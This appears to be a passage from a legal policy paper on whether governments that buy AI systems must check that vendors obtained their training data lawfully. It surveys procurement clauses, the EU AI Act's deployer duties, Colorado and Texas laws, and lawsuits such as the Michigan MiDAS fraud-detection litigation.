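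GSA had received more than 75 comments on the draft clause by August. Nvidia argued that the draft put duties on publishers that might never receive government data, while Palantir, which runs other companies' models on its platform, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for models it does not control (Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the proposal and said the agency lacked authority to make a government-wide rule. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) similarly argued that contractors in general can answer only for what they control.

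GSA largely accepted these arguments. It tied the flow-down to companies that handle government data and asked contractors to use best efforts to vet them. As Nvidia's Bruce Andrews put it, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." This is the right approach for keeping claimants' letters safe, because a developer that never receives a letter cannot leak it.

This rule is the wrong one for finding out how a model was trained, because the developer is the one who knows. Nvidia's argument would exempt the developer and Palantir's would exempt the platform, so if GSA accepted both for training data, no company would have to answer for it. The objection about control is also weaker here than it looks. A reseller cannot change how a developer trained a model, but it can decline to offer one whose developer won't explain where the data came from.

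Reactions to the final text were warmer. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that the procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman said "Hallelujah" about the near-disappearance of the neutrality principles. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the text a significant improvement for safeguarding government data, but warned that officials could still use the vague duty of objectivity to pressure a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation was concerned about the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase she said could mean very different things to different people. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still saw terms that could keep technology companies out of the public sector. In this coverage, supporters and critics of the clause argued about bias, open models and government data, but none asked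 for a term on the lawfulness of training data.

### Clauses and guidance in other countries

The European Commission's Community of Practice on Public Procurement of AI, a group of public buyers, published its updated *EU model contractual clauses for AI* in March 2025. One version is for high-risk systems as the AI Act defines them, and a lighter one is for other systems. An agency attaches the clauses to its main contract. The high-risk version, which closely follows the Act, requires the supplier to apply proper data governance to its training and testing datasets, including how it collected them, where they came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. The supplier must also cover these points in its technical documentation, so the agency gets information that the RCMP never got from Babel Street. The agency can also have the supplier audited.

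These clauses require the supplier to indemnify the agency against claims, including those from regulators, that the supplier's datasets infringe someone's privacy or intellectual property rights. This gives the supplier a financial reason to check that it obtained the data lawfully, although the clauses do not make it explicitly promise that it did. They leave price, general liability and most intellectual property questions to the main contract, so an agency that caps the supplier's liability there could weaken the indemnity without noticing. The clauses are also voluntary, and a large developer may offer a city with a small budget its own terms instead.

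Britain's procurement policy note PPN 017, *Improving Transparency of AI use in Procurement* (Cabinet Office, 2025), contains optional questions about whether bidders used AI to write their tenders and whether they will use it to deliver the service. A vendor could answer both truthfully without mentioning training data. The older *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) advise buyers to consider data quality and bias early, and to avoid systems they cannot understand. The most useful British instrument for learning about a vendor's data is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which is not a purchasing rule. It requires central departments to publish records of certain algorithmic tools, and the template has fields for the data behind them. Departments that must fill in those fields have a reason to ask the vendor, though the reply may be as vague as those the GovAI Coalition received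 on its forms. Most police forces and councils are outside the mandatory scheme.

In Canada, the Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019, revised in 2025) puts the duty on the department. Before using a system that makes or supports administrative decisions, the department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a scored questionnaire that asks who collected the training data. It must also have measures to ensure that the system's data is traceable and lawfully collected. If the software is proprietary, the government must keep the right to access and test it, and to let outsiders audit it.

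On paper, this is stronger than anything in the US memoranda, and it does not depend on vendors' voluntary promises. But the directive only covers administrative decisions about people, such as whether to grant a permit. A police search for a suspect's face may not count as one, so the directive might not have applied to the RCMP's use of Clearview. It also places no duties on the vendor, so a department that needs information from a vendor must have required it in the contract.

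Australia's Digital Transformation Agency offers *AI model clauses* (version 2.0) for agencies to choose from. The clauses distinguish between sellers that use AI while providing a service, such as a consultant drafting a report, and sellers that supply an AI system. Agencies can use them to require sellers to get approval before using AI and to restrict what sellers do with agency data. Australia's policy on government use of AI separately requires agencies to assess the impact of certain uses, and the government's assessment guidance includes questions about the suitability of data and of any model the agency has bought. A conscientious official would probably ask where the data and model came from, but an official who treats suitability as a matter of accuracy could answer the questions without doing so.

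California's generative AI purchasing rules require bidders to disclose any generative AI that they intend to supply, or to use in ways that materially affect the contract, and to complete a reporting form. Bidders that fail to do so risk disqualification. Separately, a state law, AB 2013, has required developers since January 2026 to post a summary of the data used to train generative AI systems available to Californians. The summary must state the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the datasets include copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed them.

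That law helps purchasing officials more than most procurement rules do, because every buyer can read the developer's summary before asking for bids. The summary can be as vague as "collected from the internet", and the developer does not have to say whether it collected the data lawfully. But if a developer discloses copyrighted material and no licences, the agency knows to ask whether it had permission to use that material.

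### Terms that only the agency can enforce

A contract generally binds only the companies and agencies that signed it, and only they can enforce it. A writer whose book trained the benefits office's model cannot ordinarily sue the reseller for neglecting the checks required by its contract. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the US Supreme Court refused to let a county sue drug manufacturers for overcharging public clinics in breach of their pricing agreements with the federal government. The agreements existed to help those clinics, but the clinics had no right to enforce them. English law lets outsiders enforce some terms written for their benefit, but public contracts commonly exclude that right.

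So the agency has to act, but it may not want to. Its staff depend on the product and suspending it would delay their work, while a breach that harmed strangers years ago has no consequences for the agency. The RCMP, whose contract required Babel Street to obey Canadian privacy law, still cited the risk of litigation as a reason not to press the company about its data. An agency can remain dependent on a vendor even after a public scandal. In 2019 the High Court in London found that defects in Horizon, accounting software that Fujitsu ran for Britain's state-owned Post Office, could create false shortfalls in branch accounts. The Post Office had prosecuted many of its branch managers over such shortfalls. It kept extending Fujitsu's contract for years afterwards because it had no replacement ready.

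If a contract ends for cause, the GSA clause also limits what the vendor must pay towards removing its system to 25% of the value of the affected order. If the benefits office had placed a $200,000 order and removal cost $120,000, it would recover no more than $50,000 of that cost. Some vendors offered their models to agencies for $1 in 2025, and at that price the cap would be 25 cents. The office might have a claim for other losses, but it would need the staff and patience to pursue it. GAO found that the agencies it examined were not even systematically recording lessons from their AI purchases.

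The US False Claims Act lets a private person, such as a whistleblower, sue on the government's behalf when a contractor makes a false claim for payment, and keep a share of what the government recovers. An engineer who knew that an integrator was secretly training on claimants' letters might use it. But in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that the falsehood must be material to the government's decision to pay. If an agency knew of the violation and kept paying in full, that is strong evidence that the falsehood was not material. An agency that tolerates a breach therefore weakens the whistleblower's case as well as its own. The Act is also little help with unlawful training data unless the vendor has made a promise about that data that could prove false.

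Governments sometimes enforce technology contracts. In 2009 Indiana cancelled IBM's contract to modernise its welfare system after complaints about delays and errors, and it sued the following year. The state's Supreme Court found in 2016 that IBM had materially breached the contract, and in 2017 a judge awarded the state a net $78 million. The state acted because its own residents were getting bad service, which voters and legislators could see. No government appears to have ended an AI contract, or sued over one, because the vendor had trained on unlawful data.

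It is too early to expect much enforcement of the GSA clause, which had been in effect for less than seven weeks by early December 2026. No agency had by then publicly reported suspending a product or ending a contract under it, though outsiders might not find out if one did, since violation notices go to the contracting officer. The EU clauses have been available for longer, but no dispute over them has been publicly reported either. The federal government's removal of Anthropic earlier in 2026 shows that a determined customer will sometimes drop a vendor it depends on. In that case, however, the Pentagon wanted a contract term for its own benefit and was prepared to lose a leading supplier to get it.

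## Do the deployer duties in recent AI laws close the gap?

Contract terms on training data help only if the agency includes and enforces them. AI laws impose duties on the agency directly. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed duties. Under the Act, an agency that buys a system is normally the deployer, and its vendor is the provider. Providers of high-risk systems must keep track of where their training data came from, but nothing in the Act expressly requires a deployer to check whether anyone obtained that data lawfully. In July 2026 the EU also postponed most of the duties on public buyers until December 2027. Colorado's new law and the Council of Europe's AI convention don't expressly require deployers to make that check either. A Texas law comes closest to requiring it, but only for systems that identify people.

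### A city's duties under Article 26

Apart from outright bans, the Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists these by use, and many are governmental, such as deciding who receives benefits, assessing students, policing and border control. Software that answers general questions about council services is usually not high-risk, so an agency that buys it has none of the duties described here.

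Suppose a city buys software that predicts whether applicants qualify for housing benefit, a high-risk use. The vendor trained it on tenants' bank records from a data broker that had no right to sell them. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the full text of the city's main duties.

| Duty | What the city must do | Would this reveal where the bank records came from? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Use the software as the provider instructs | Only if the instructions describe the training data |
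| Human oversight | Assign trained staff with the authority to oversee it | No |
| Input data | Ensure that data under its control is relevant and representative | No |
| Monitoring | Watch how the software performs, report risks and suspend use if necessary | Only if someone already suspects a problem |
| Logs | Keep those it controls for at least six months | No |
| Registration | Register its own use and avoid unregistered systems | No, though the entry includes a statement by the provider |
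| Notice | Tell applicants that it uses the software | No |

The duty on input data does not cover training data. The Act's definitions, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), define training data as what a developer uses to fit a system's parameters, and input data as what the system receives or acquires in order to produce an output. Under this duty, the city must therefore consider whether the applicants' details it enters are relevant, but not whether they are lawful or how the vendor obtained the tenants' records.

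Registration is the only duty in Article 26 that requires the city to check anything about the provider. Article 49 requires public authorities to register themselves and their use of a high-risk system in an EU database, and Article 26 forbids them to use a system its provider has not registered. The provider's entry includes a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements and, if it processes personal data, complies with data protection law. The city can read this declaration, but it is the provider's own assurance. For policing, migration and border control, providers register in a non-public section of the database and do not have to include the declaration, so the public learns least about some of the most intrusive systems.

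### The file that the city does not receive

Article 10 puts the duty to track training data on the provider. Its data governance must cover how it collected the data, where the data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. The provider's technical documentation must describe this. In the housing example, the documentation should show that the records came from a broker and that banks had originally collected them to process payments, so a data protection regulator reading it would quickly see the problem.

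Article 10 of the EU AI Act does not list lawful collection among its quality criteria. Datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible for the system's purpose. Stolen bank records could meet all of these criteria. The theft would still break other laws, but a provider could satisfy much of Article 10 by accurately recording where the data came from.

The provider keeps the technical documentation for regulators. The city receives instructions for use, which under Article 13 must include relevant information about the training data "when appropriate". A vendor might decide that a sentence about the tenants' ages and incomes is enough.

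Regulators may not read the documentation either. For most systems in Annex III, the provider assesses its own compliance before selling, and only some biometric systems need an outside assessor. A national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act's product rules, can later demand the documentation and the datasets. Under the 2026 amendments, bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through that authority. Anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can complain to the authority, including a tenant whose records trained the software, but the tenant would first have to learn that the records were used.

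One good inspection of a vendor's records would be cheaper than separate inspections by every city that buys the software, but the Act does not guarantee that anyone will carry it out before the cities start using the software.

### When the buyer becomes the provider

A public authority can itself be a provider. If the city commissioned the benefits software and put it into service under its own name, it would have to meet the provider's duties, including those on the origin of data.

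Article 25 can also turn a buyer into a provider after the purchase if the buyer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a city might buy a general writing assistant and then configure it to decide benefit claims. The city would then need to know about the training data, but the company that developed the assistant would have that information.

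The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended Article 25 to deal with this problem. The original provider must give the new one technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and allow it targeted access for testing. A provider that breaches this duty can now be fined. But the duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A vendor can put that restriction in its standard terms, and a city that ignores it would take on the provider's duties with no right under this rule to the vendor's help.

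Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information the provider needs to comply. The amended text exempts suppliers of most free and open-source components, but not suppliers of general-purpose AI models. The requirement should help an integrator that built benefits software on another company's model. But a city that is only a deployer is not a party to that agreement and has no right under Article 25 to see what the integrator learned.

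### Could Articles 26 and 27 imply a duty to check?

Article 27 requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before using it, except for systems used in critical infrastructure. According to Recital 96, the assessment is meant to protect fundamental rights, which include privacy and data protection under the EU's charter. A city that knows nothing about the bank records might therefore be unable to assess its software properly. In *Bridges*, the English Court of Appeal reasoned similarly that police could not consider discrimination without making enquiries about the software's bias.

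The wording of Article 27 makes this argument difficult. The assessment covers the impact "that the use of such system may produce", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*. The city must describe how and how often it will use the software, which groups that use is likely to affect, what harm they risk, how staff will oversee the software and what the city will do if that harm occurs. Those groups are mainly benefit applicants. The tenants in the training data may live in another country, and the broker violated their rights before the city bought anything. A court following *Bridges* could require the city to investigate bias against applicants without requiring it to investigate the broker.

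The argument is stronger if using the system exposes people in the data. If the software could reveal a tenant's bank balance, the tenant would be among those affected by its use. The same applies to the millions of people in a face-search tool's database, whose faces are compared with every uploaded photograph. In both cases the city or police force would have to assess the risk to those people, which it could hardly do without asking how their data got into the system. The argument is weakest for a model that retains no trace of anyone but works better because of the unlawful data.

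Article 26 also requires a deployer to suspend a system and inform the provider and the regulator if it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A regulator's finding that the benefits software leaks bank records would trigger this duty. A finding that the vendor bought the records unlawfully might not, because using the software did not cause the violation. The duty starts only when the city has a reason for concern, so it does not require the city to look for one.

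The Act's structure also counts against an implied duty. Article 10 expressly requires providers to address the origin of data, while Article 26 gives deployers a data duty limited to inputs. Courts would need a good reason to infer that deployers must also check the legality of training data.

The better legal basis for a check is outside the Act. Article 26 preserves deployers' duties under other laws, and deployers must use the information the provider gives them in any data protection impact assessment the law requires. A city whose software retains personal data must therefore make the "appropriate assessment" of the developer's training that the European Data Protection Board expects under the GDPR. The 2026 amendments let a deployer reuse the relevant parts of its data protection assessment in its Article 27 assessment, so one investigation could serve both. They also require the AI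 Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the Act, to develop a questionnaire for Article 27. Including a question about the origin of training data would prompt many officials to ask about it, though it would not create a new legal duty.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, and that public authorities can assess systems more deeply or decline to use them. On this view, vendors could not challenge such decisions under the EU's internal market rules, because deciding not to deploy a product is more like a rule on how goods are sold than a rule on how they are made. If this is right, the city can refuse software whose vendor won't explain its data, but Article 27 doesn't require the city to ask for that explanation, only to assess the effects of its own use.

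### What developers of general-purpose models must publish

Article 53 of the Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, to produce a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. The policy must include a way to identify and respect rights holders' decisions to opt out of text and data mining. These duties have applied to newly released models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

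The AI Office's template for the summary covers public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, data from the developer's own users and synthetic data. Larger developers must list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content taken. A public buyer can learn something about the training data from this summary without negotiating for it. If the list includes a known pirate library or a forum where people discuss their illnesses, the buyer can ask the vendor about it.

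The summary will not show whether a developer had permission for each book, or its legal basis for using personal data. A small website may supply very sensitive material and still fall outside the top 10%. The developer must give more information to companies that build products on its model, including the type and provenance of the training data. An agency receives that information only if it builds a system itself or persuades the integrator to share it.

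Article 53 also does not cover many systems that governments use in serious decisions. A tool that only recognises faces or scores benefit applications is not a general-purpose model, so its developer does not have to publish a training summary. Article 10 applies if the tool is high-risk, but the documentation about its training data goes to regulators. A city may therefore find it easier to learn how its writing assistant was trained than how its benefits software was.

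### Does searching scraped faces count as using a banned system?

Article 5(1)(e) is the Act's clearest ban on a method of collecting data. Since February 2025, it has prohibited selling or using AI systems that "create or expand facial recognition databases through the untargeted scraping of facial images" from the internet or CCTV. The ban clearly applies to a company that uses AI to build such a database for the EU market, but less clearly to a police force that only searches the database, as Clearview AI's customers do.

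On the narrow reading, the company has two systems. One scrapes the web and expands the database, and the other compares a photograph submitted by an officer with the stored faces. The police use only the second. Because breaches of Article 5 can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, courts may hesitate to extend the ban beyond its literal wording.

On the broad reading, the scraper, database and search screen are parts of one product, so an officer who subscribes to it uses a system that expands a database through scraping, even if the officer never starts a scrape. This reading fits the aim of the ban better, because vendors would earn much less from scraping faces if nobody could lawfully search them. It is strongest for a service that adds new photographs throughout the subscription and weakest for a fixed copy of a database whose vendor has stopped scraping.

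A ban that lawmakers added in 2026 can support either reading. It prohibits AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, but a deployer breaches it only by using the system for that purpose. Under the recitals, a deployer may use such a system for lawful purposes even if the provider failed to install the required safeguards. This could mean that deployers do not generally answer for a provider's breach of Article 5, or that lawmakers knew how to limit a ban on use to a deployer's purpose and chose not to for scraped faces. The narrow reading seems more likely to succeed where a vendor can show that its search tool is separate from its scraper. No court appears to have decided the question.

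Neither reading covers every model trained on scraped faces. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude image databases that developers use only to train or test a model, without identifying the people in them. A police force could therefore buy software trained on millions of scraped faces and use it to search its own lawful collection of photographs without breaching Article 5(1)(e).

If searching a scraped database is not banned, Article 26 will restrict how police do it once the high-risk rules apply. To search for a particular suspect or convicted person, police must get authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, unless they are initially identifying a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. They must record every use in the police file and report annually to regulators. The RCMP could not account for hundreds of its searches, and a force in that position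 would struggle to comply. But these rules govern why police search for a face, and a well-documented search could still use unlawfully collected photographs.

### Exemptions and fines

The Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whichever organisation uses them. An intelligence service can therefore buy a system for national security work without following Articles 26 and 27. The word "exclusively" limits the exemption, so the Act still covers a police force that uses the same product for both terrorism cases and burglaries.

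Breaching Article 26 of the EU AI Act can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But Article 99(8) lets each member state decide how far regulators may fine its public authorities. A state could exempt its agencies, as Germany generally does under the GDPR. The EU's own institutions face lower limits of €1.5 million for prohibited practices and €750,000 for other breaches.

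Skipping an impact assessment is even less certain to lead to a fine, because breaches of Article 27 are not on the list of those that carry the €15 million maximum. The 2026 amendments added breaches of the supply-chain rules in Article 25 to that list but not breaches of Article 27, so any penalty must come from national law.

### A system bought in 2025

The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect six days earlier, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The EU cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. If a vendor first sold a system before the new date, the high-risk rules apply to it only after a significant change in its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

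Suppose the city signed a five-year contract for its benefits software in June 2025.

| Date | What happens | Effect on the city |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans in Article 5 start to apply | The city must not buy a banned system |
| June 2025 | The city signs the contract | No high-risk duties |
| 2 August 2026 | Original start of the high-risk duties | None, because of the postponement |
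| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for newly marketed Annex III systems | None if the software's design has not changed significantly |
| June 2030 | The contract ends | The city may have used the software for five years without these duties |
| 2 August 2030 | Extra time ends for older systems intended for public authorities | The city and vendor must comply if the city still uses the software |

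If the vendor replaced the underlying model in 2028, that would probably count as a significant design change, and the high-risk duties would apply from then. Changing the colour scheme would not count. Many updates fall in between, and the law firm COBALT points out that the regulation does not define "substantial change", so a vendor has some reason to describe an update as minor.

The extra time applies to the product rather than to each contract. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a vendor that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model if the design stays the same. A neighbouring city could buy the benefits software in 2029 and still have no high-risk duties until August 2030. By then the vendor would have to document training data it may have bought seven or eight years earlier from a broker that may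 no longer exist.

The registration rules in Article 49 still take effect on the general start date of August 2026, because the amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems and Article 49 is in Section 5. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1, so an agency can reasonably argue that it has nothing to register until those rules apply.

The GDPR has no such postponement, so the city must already comply with it if the software processes personal data. Until 2030, the GDPR therefore gives the city a stronger reason to ask about the bank records than the AI Act does.

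### Colorado, the Council of Europe and Texas

Three other instruments also apply, or may apply, to government use of AI.

| | Colorado's 2026 law | Council of Europe convention | Texas's 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are public agencies covered? | Unclear | Yes, through each state's own measures | Yes, except public universities and hospital districts |
| What must the vendor tell the buyer about training data? | Its categories, as far as known | Each state decides | Nothing |
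| Must the buyer check that the data was lawful? | No | No express duty | No express duty, but some unlawful image gathering can make its own use unlawful |
| Who enforces it? | State attorney general | States, with monitoring by a joint conference | State attorney general |

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people in listed areas, which include public benefits but not policing.

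Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires a developer to tell each deployer the categories of data used to train the tool, "to the extent known". The vendor of the benefits software could write "financial transaction records" and comply without mentioning the broker. An integrator that doesn't know what data its product's model was trained on could write even less. Deployers must notify people that they use such a tool, keep records for three years and explain the tool's role after an adverse decision. People can also ask for human review of the decision where commercially reasonable. These duties help a rejected applicant, but they don't help a tenant whose bank records were used to train the tool.

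Colorado's law defines a deployer as a person doing business in the state, and it is unclear whether that includes a public agency. The law covers "essential government services and public benefits", which suggests that lawmakers had agencies in mind, but the phrase could also refer to companies that run those services for the state. In discrimination cases, courts must decide how much of the fault lies with the developer and how much with the deployer, and generally neither can use an indemnity to escape liability for its own discriminatory acts. Using an automated tool is also no defence for breaching other legal duties, but this rule matters only where a buyer already has a duty, and the law creates none concerning the origin of training data.

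The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Signatories include the EU, the United States and Britain, but the convention binds only those that ratify it. They must apply it to the AI activities of public authorities, and of companies acting on their behalf, throughout a system's life cycle. They must protect privacy, assess risks, ensure accountability for harm to human rights and provide remedies. The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security.

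The convention covers an agency's decision to buy a system and its use of that system, because both are the agency's own activities. States must also address the risks from companies that act for themselves, such as the developer of a general product. The convention therefore gives governments a reason to close the gap, but they can choose how. One state could require agencies to check training data, and another could rely on its existing privacy law.

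Texas links a government buyer more closely to its vendor's breach. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in effect since 1 January 2026, bars state and local bodies from deploying AI to identify a specific person using images gathered from the internet or other public sources without that person's consent, if the gathering would infringe the person's rights under the constitution or state or federal law. The text does not require the agency to have gathered the images itself, so a county could break the law by deploying a search tool bought from a vendor that had gathered them unlawfully.

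It is difficult to identify a right that the vendor infringed. Texas's biometric privacy law generally requires companies to inform people and obtain their consent before capturing their face geometry for a commercial purpose. The 2026 law clarifies that a photograph's presence online does not count as consent unless the person in it made it public. But it also exempts AI systems developed or deployed to investigate crime, and a vendor selling to police would rely on that exemption. Someone who took their own photograph might argue that the vendor infringed their copyright, but whether scraping is fair use remains disputed. The same provision excludes data generated from photographs from its definition of biometric data, but the rule on gathering images does not depend on that definition.

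Cameron County approved a Clearview contract on condition that the contract passed a legal review. The county would need to know how Clearview obtained its images and which exemptions apply. If a consumer complained, the attorney general could ask the county what type of data was used to train the system, even though no Texas rule requires the county to get that information from the vendor before buying.

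The law's penalties range from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that can be corrected and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one that cannot, with daily penalties for continuing violations. But the attorney general must first give notice, and cannot sue an agency that corrects the problem within 60 days, documents the correction and changes its policies to prevent a repeat. A county could probably avoid a penalty by cancelling its subscription. Individuals cannot sue under the law, so someone whose photograph is in the database depends on the attorney general to act against another part of the government.

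## Who can people harmed by a bought system sue?

Regulators enforce most of the recent AI laws, so someone who wants compensation or a fresh decision usually has to sue under older law. In the United States, that person can sue the agency, its officials or the vendor, and each has a different defence. The most fully documented example is from Michigan, whose Unemployment Insurance Agency bought a system called MiDAS. By the agency's count, system errors led it to wrongly accuse about 40,000 people of fraud (Michigan Public, *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement*, 2023). Patti Jo Cahoo, who received a bill for more than $34,000, sued in 2017.

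### How MiDAS found fraud

In 2010 the state hired CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company, to run the project office, and in 2011 it hired FAST Enterprises to adapt its commercial software. MiDAS cost $52 million, according to Bridge Michigan, and opened to claimants in October 2013. A 2020 ruling in Cahoo's case, the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, sets out the process, which could run almost entirely without staff:

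1. MiDAS compared claims with employers' wage records and sent a questionnaire when it found a discrepancy.
2. The claimant had 10 days to reply online or 14 by post.
3. If no reply came, MiDAS recorded that the claimant had lied on purpose. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the claimant denied any intent.
4. MiDAS issued notices and a bill for the overpayment plus a penalty of two to four times that amount.
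5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS demanded payment and then began seizing tax refunds. The agency could also take part of the person's wages.

MiDAS also averaged earnings across weeks, so someone who had worked for part of a period could appear to have earned wages while drawing benefits. It calculated that another claimant, Khadija Cole, had earned $733.45 every week for about three months.

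Cahoo drew benefits in the first half of 2013. Her former employer said she had quit, and in May 2014 an agency employee opened a fraud case. MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account, which she says she did not see. A year later, it found fraud because she had not answered, and charged her $7,095 for the benefits and a $28,380 penalty. She filed for bankruptcy in 2016. She later admitted that the notices had been in her account and that she had periodically deleted the agency's emails, which weakened her claim that the agency never told her.

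The state's auditor general reviewed 22,000 of MiDAS's fraud findings, and 93% involved no fraud, according to *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a ruling by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan. That figure is a share of fraud accusations, not of all claims. A larger review, which the agency finished in 2017, covered 62,784 findings and found that 85% of the fully automated ones were wrong, as were 44% of those in which staff had played some part. Findings involving staff were still often wrong partly because employees applied the same fixed rules as the software.

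The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, and the US Department of Labor found that November that these decisions had violated federal regulations. The trial judge described MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed rules the agency had written and had no training data, so the litigation is good evidence of who pays for a harmful decision but provides little evidence about unlawfully obtained data.

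### Michigan's taxpayers paid

Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue a government without its consent, which largely prevents people from suing a state for damages in federal court. Section 1983 is the federal law under which people sue over violations of their constitutional rights, but the Supreme Court held in *Will v. Michigan Department of State Police* (1989) that a state is not a "person" that can be sued under it. Cahoo therefore could not obtain money from the agency in federal court.

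Federal judges can order state officials to stop violating the Constitution. In a separate case, *Zynda v. Arwood*, the state agreed to suspend collection under the automated system and review its fraud findings, and Cahoo got her case reconsidered that way. To get such an order, a person must show that the problem could affect them again. In *Sterling v. Feek* (2025), a Ninth Circuit case that did not involve AI, a man whom Washington State had accused of receiving overpayments met this test because he could reasonably be expected to claim unemployment benefits in the future.

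Other claimants won money in Michigan's state courts under the state constitution. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the time limit for giving notice of a claim started when the state took a person's money. The ruling allowed the case to continue, but the Michigan Department of Attorney General says it reduced the number of people who could recover. In 2022 the same court held that the claimants could receive compensation, and the state soon agreed to settle for $20 million, Michigan Public (2022) reported. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the department's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

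More than 3,000 people shared the $20 million settlement, according to Pitt McGehee Palmer Bonanni & Rivers' *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, a page from the claimants' law firm. About $6.5 million was to go to lawyers, Fox News reported, which would leave an average of roughly $4,500 each. The judge called it "a 100 percent settlement or better" for the people the lawyers could represent, given the limits set by the state's Supreme Court. Those people were fewer than one in ten of the wrongly accused, though the state had also issued refunds outside the settlement. The legislature had set aside the money for the settlement, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024), so taxpayers paid for it.

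Someone harmed by a federal agency would face different obstacles. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States over the negligence of its employees, but not over the negligence of independent contractors. It also bars claims over discretionary policy judgements, and courts have often treated the choice of a contractor as one. The government may therefore not be liable for the vendor's negligence or for the decision to hire the vendor.

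Cities cannot claim sovereign immunity, but under section 1983 they are liable only if their own policy or custom caused the violation. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after face recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifting suspect. He sued, and in 2024 the city paid $300,000 and agreed not to arrest people based on a match alone.

### Officials escaped because the facts were new

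Cahoo also sued agency employees. Qualified immunity protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right so clearly established that any reasonable official would have known about it. In 2019 the appeals court refused to grant the employees this immunity. The claimants alleged that MiDAS had cut off benefits without proper notice or a hearing, and the Supreme Court had held in 1970 that welfare recipients were entitled to a hearing before their benefits were cut off. The appeals court did not think that using a computer changed that requirement.

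Four years later, in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, the Sixth Circuit reached the opposite result and held the last two officials immune. The trial judge had refused to let the case proceed as a class action, leaving only Cahoo and three others as plaintiffs. Evidence showed that these four had already stopped receiving benefits when the state accused them through MiDAS. The state took their money or denied them new benefits months or years later, after sending notices that offered an appeal. The court granted immunity because no earlier ruling had made clear that this procedure was unconstitutional. The judges did not decide whether the forms violated the Constitution.

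This is a serious obstacle for anyone harmed by a new kind of system, because they may need an earlier case with similar facts. It also protects officials who were warned. The Labor Department told the agency's director in September 2015 that an automated system could not make fraud findings, and she disputed this. One of the two officials, a lawyer, testified that he had recommended against the rules for finding fraud and that the agency had ignored him. Even when officials lose such cases, their government usually pays.

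### Asking for a better decision instead of money

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) lets people ask a court to overturn a federal agency's decision. It does not provide damages, but the agency cannot use sovereign immunity as a defence to the claim. A court can set aside a decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if, for example, the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.

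In the Yale Journal on Regulation's *FAR from the APA*, Goodwin and Salem apply this rule to AI bought from vendors. Their main example is SweetREX, a tool that runs mainly on Google's Gemini model. The government's cost-cutting team used it to review more than a thousand sections of housing regulations, and staff who disagreed with the tool had to explain why in writing. If Gemini had picked up prejudice from internet forums and this affected a recommendation, the housing department might have relied on an improper factor without knowing it. Goodwin and Salem conclude that agencies and courts need at least some information about how the model was trained.

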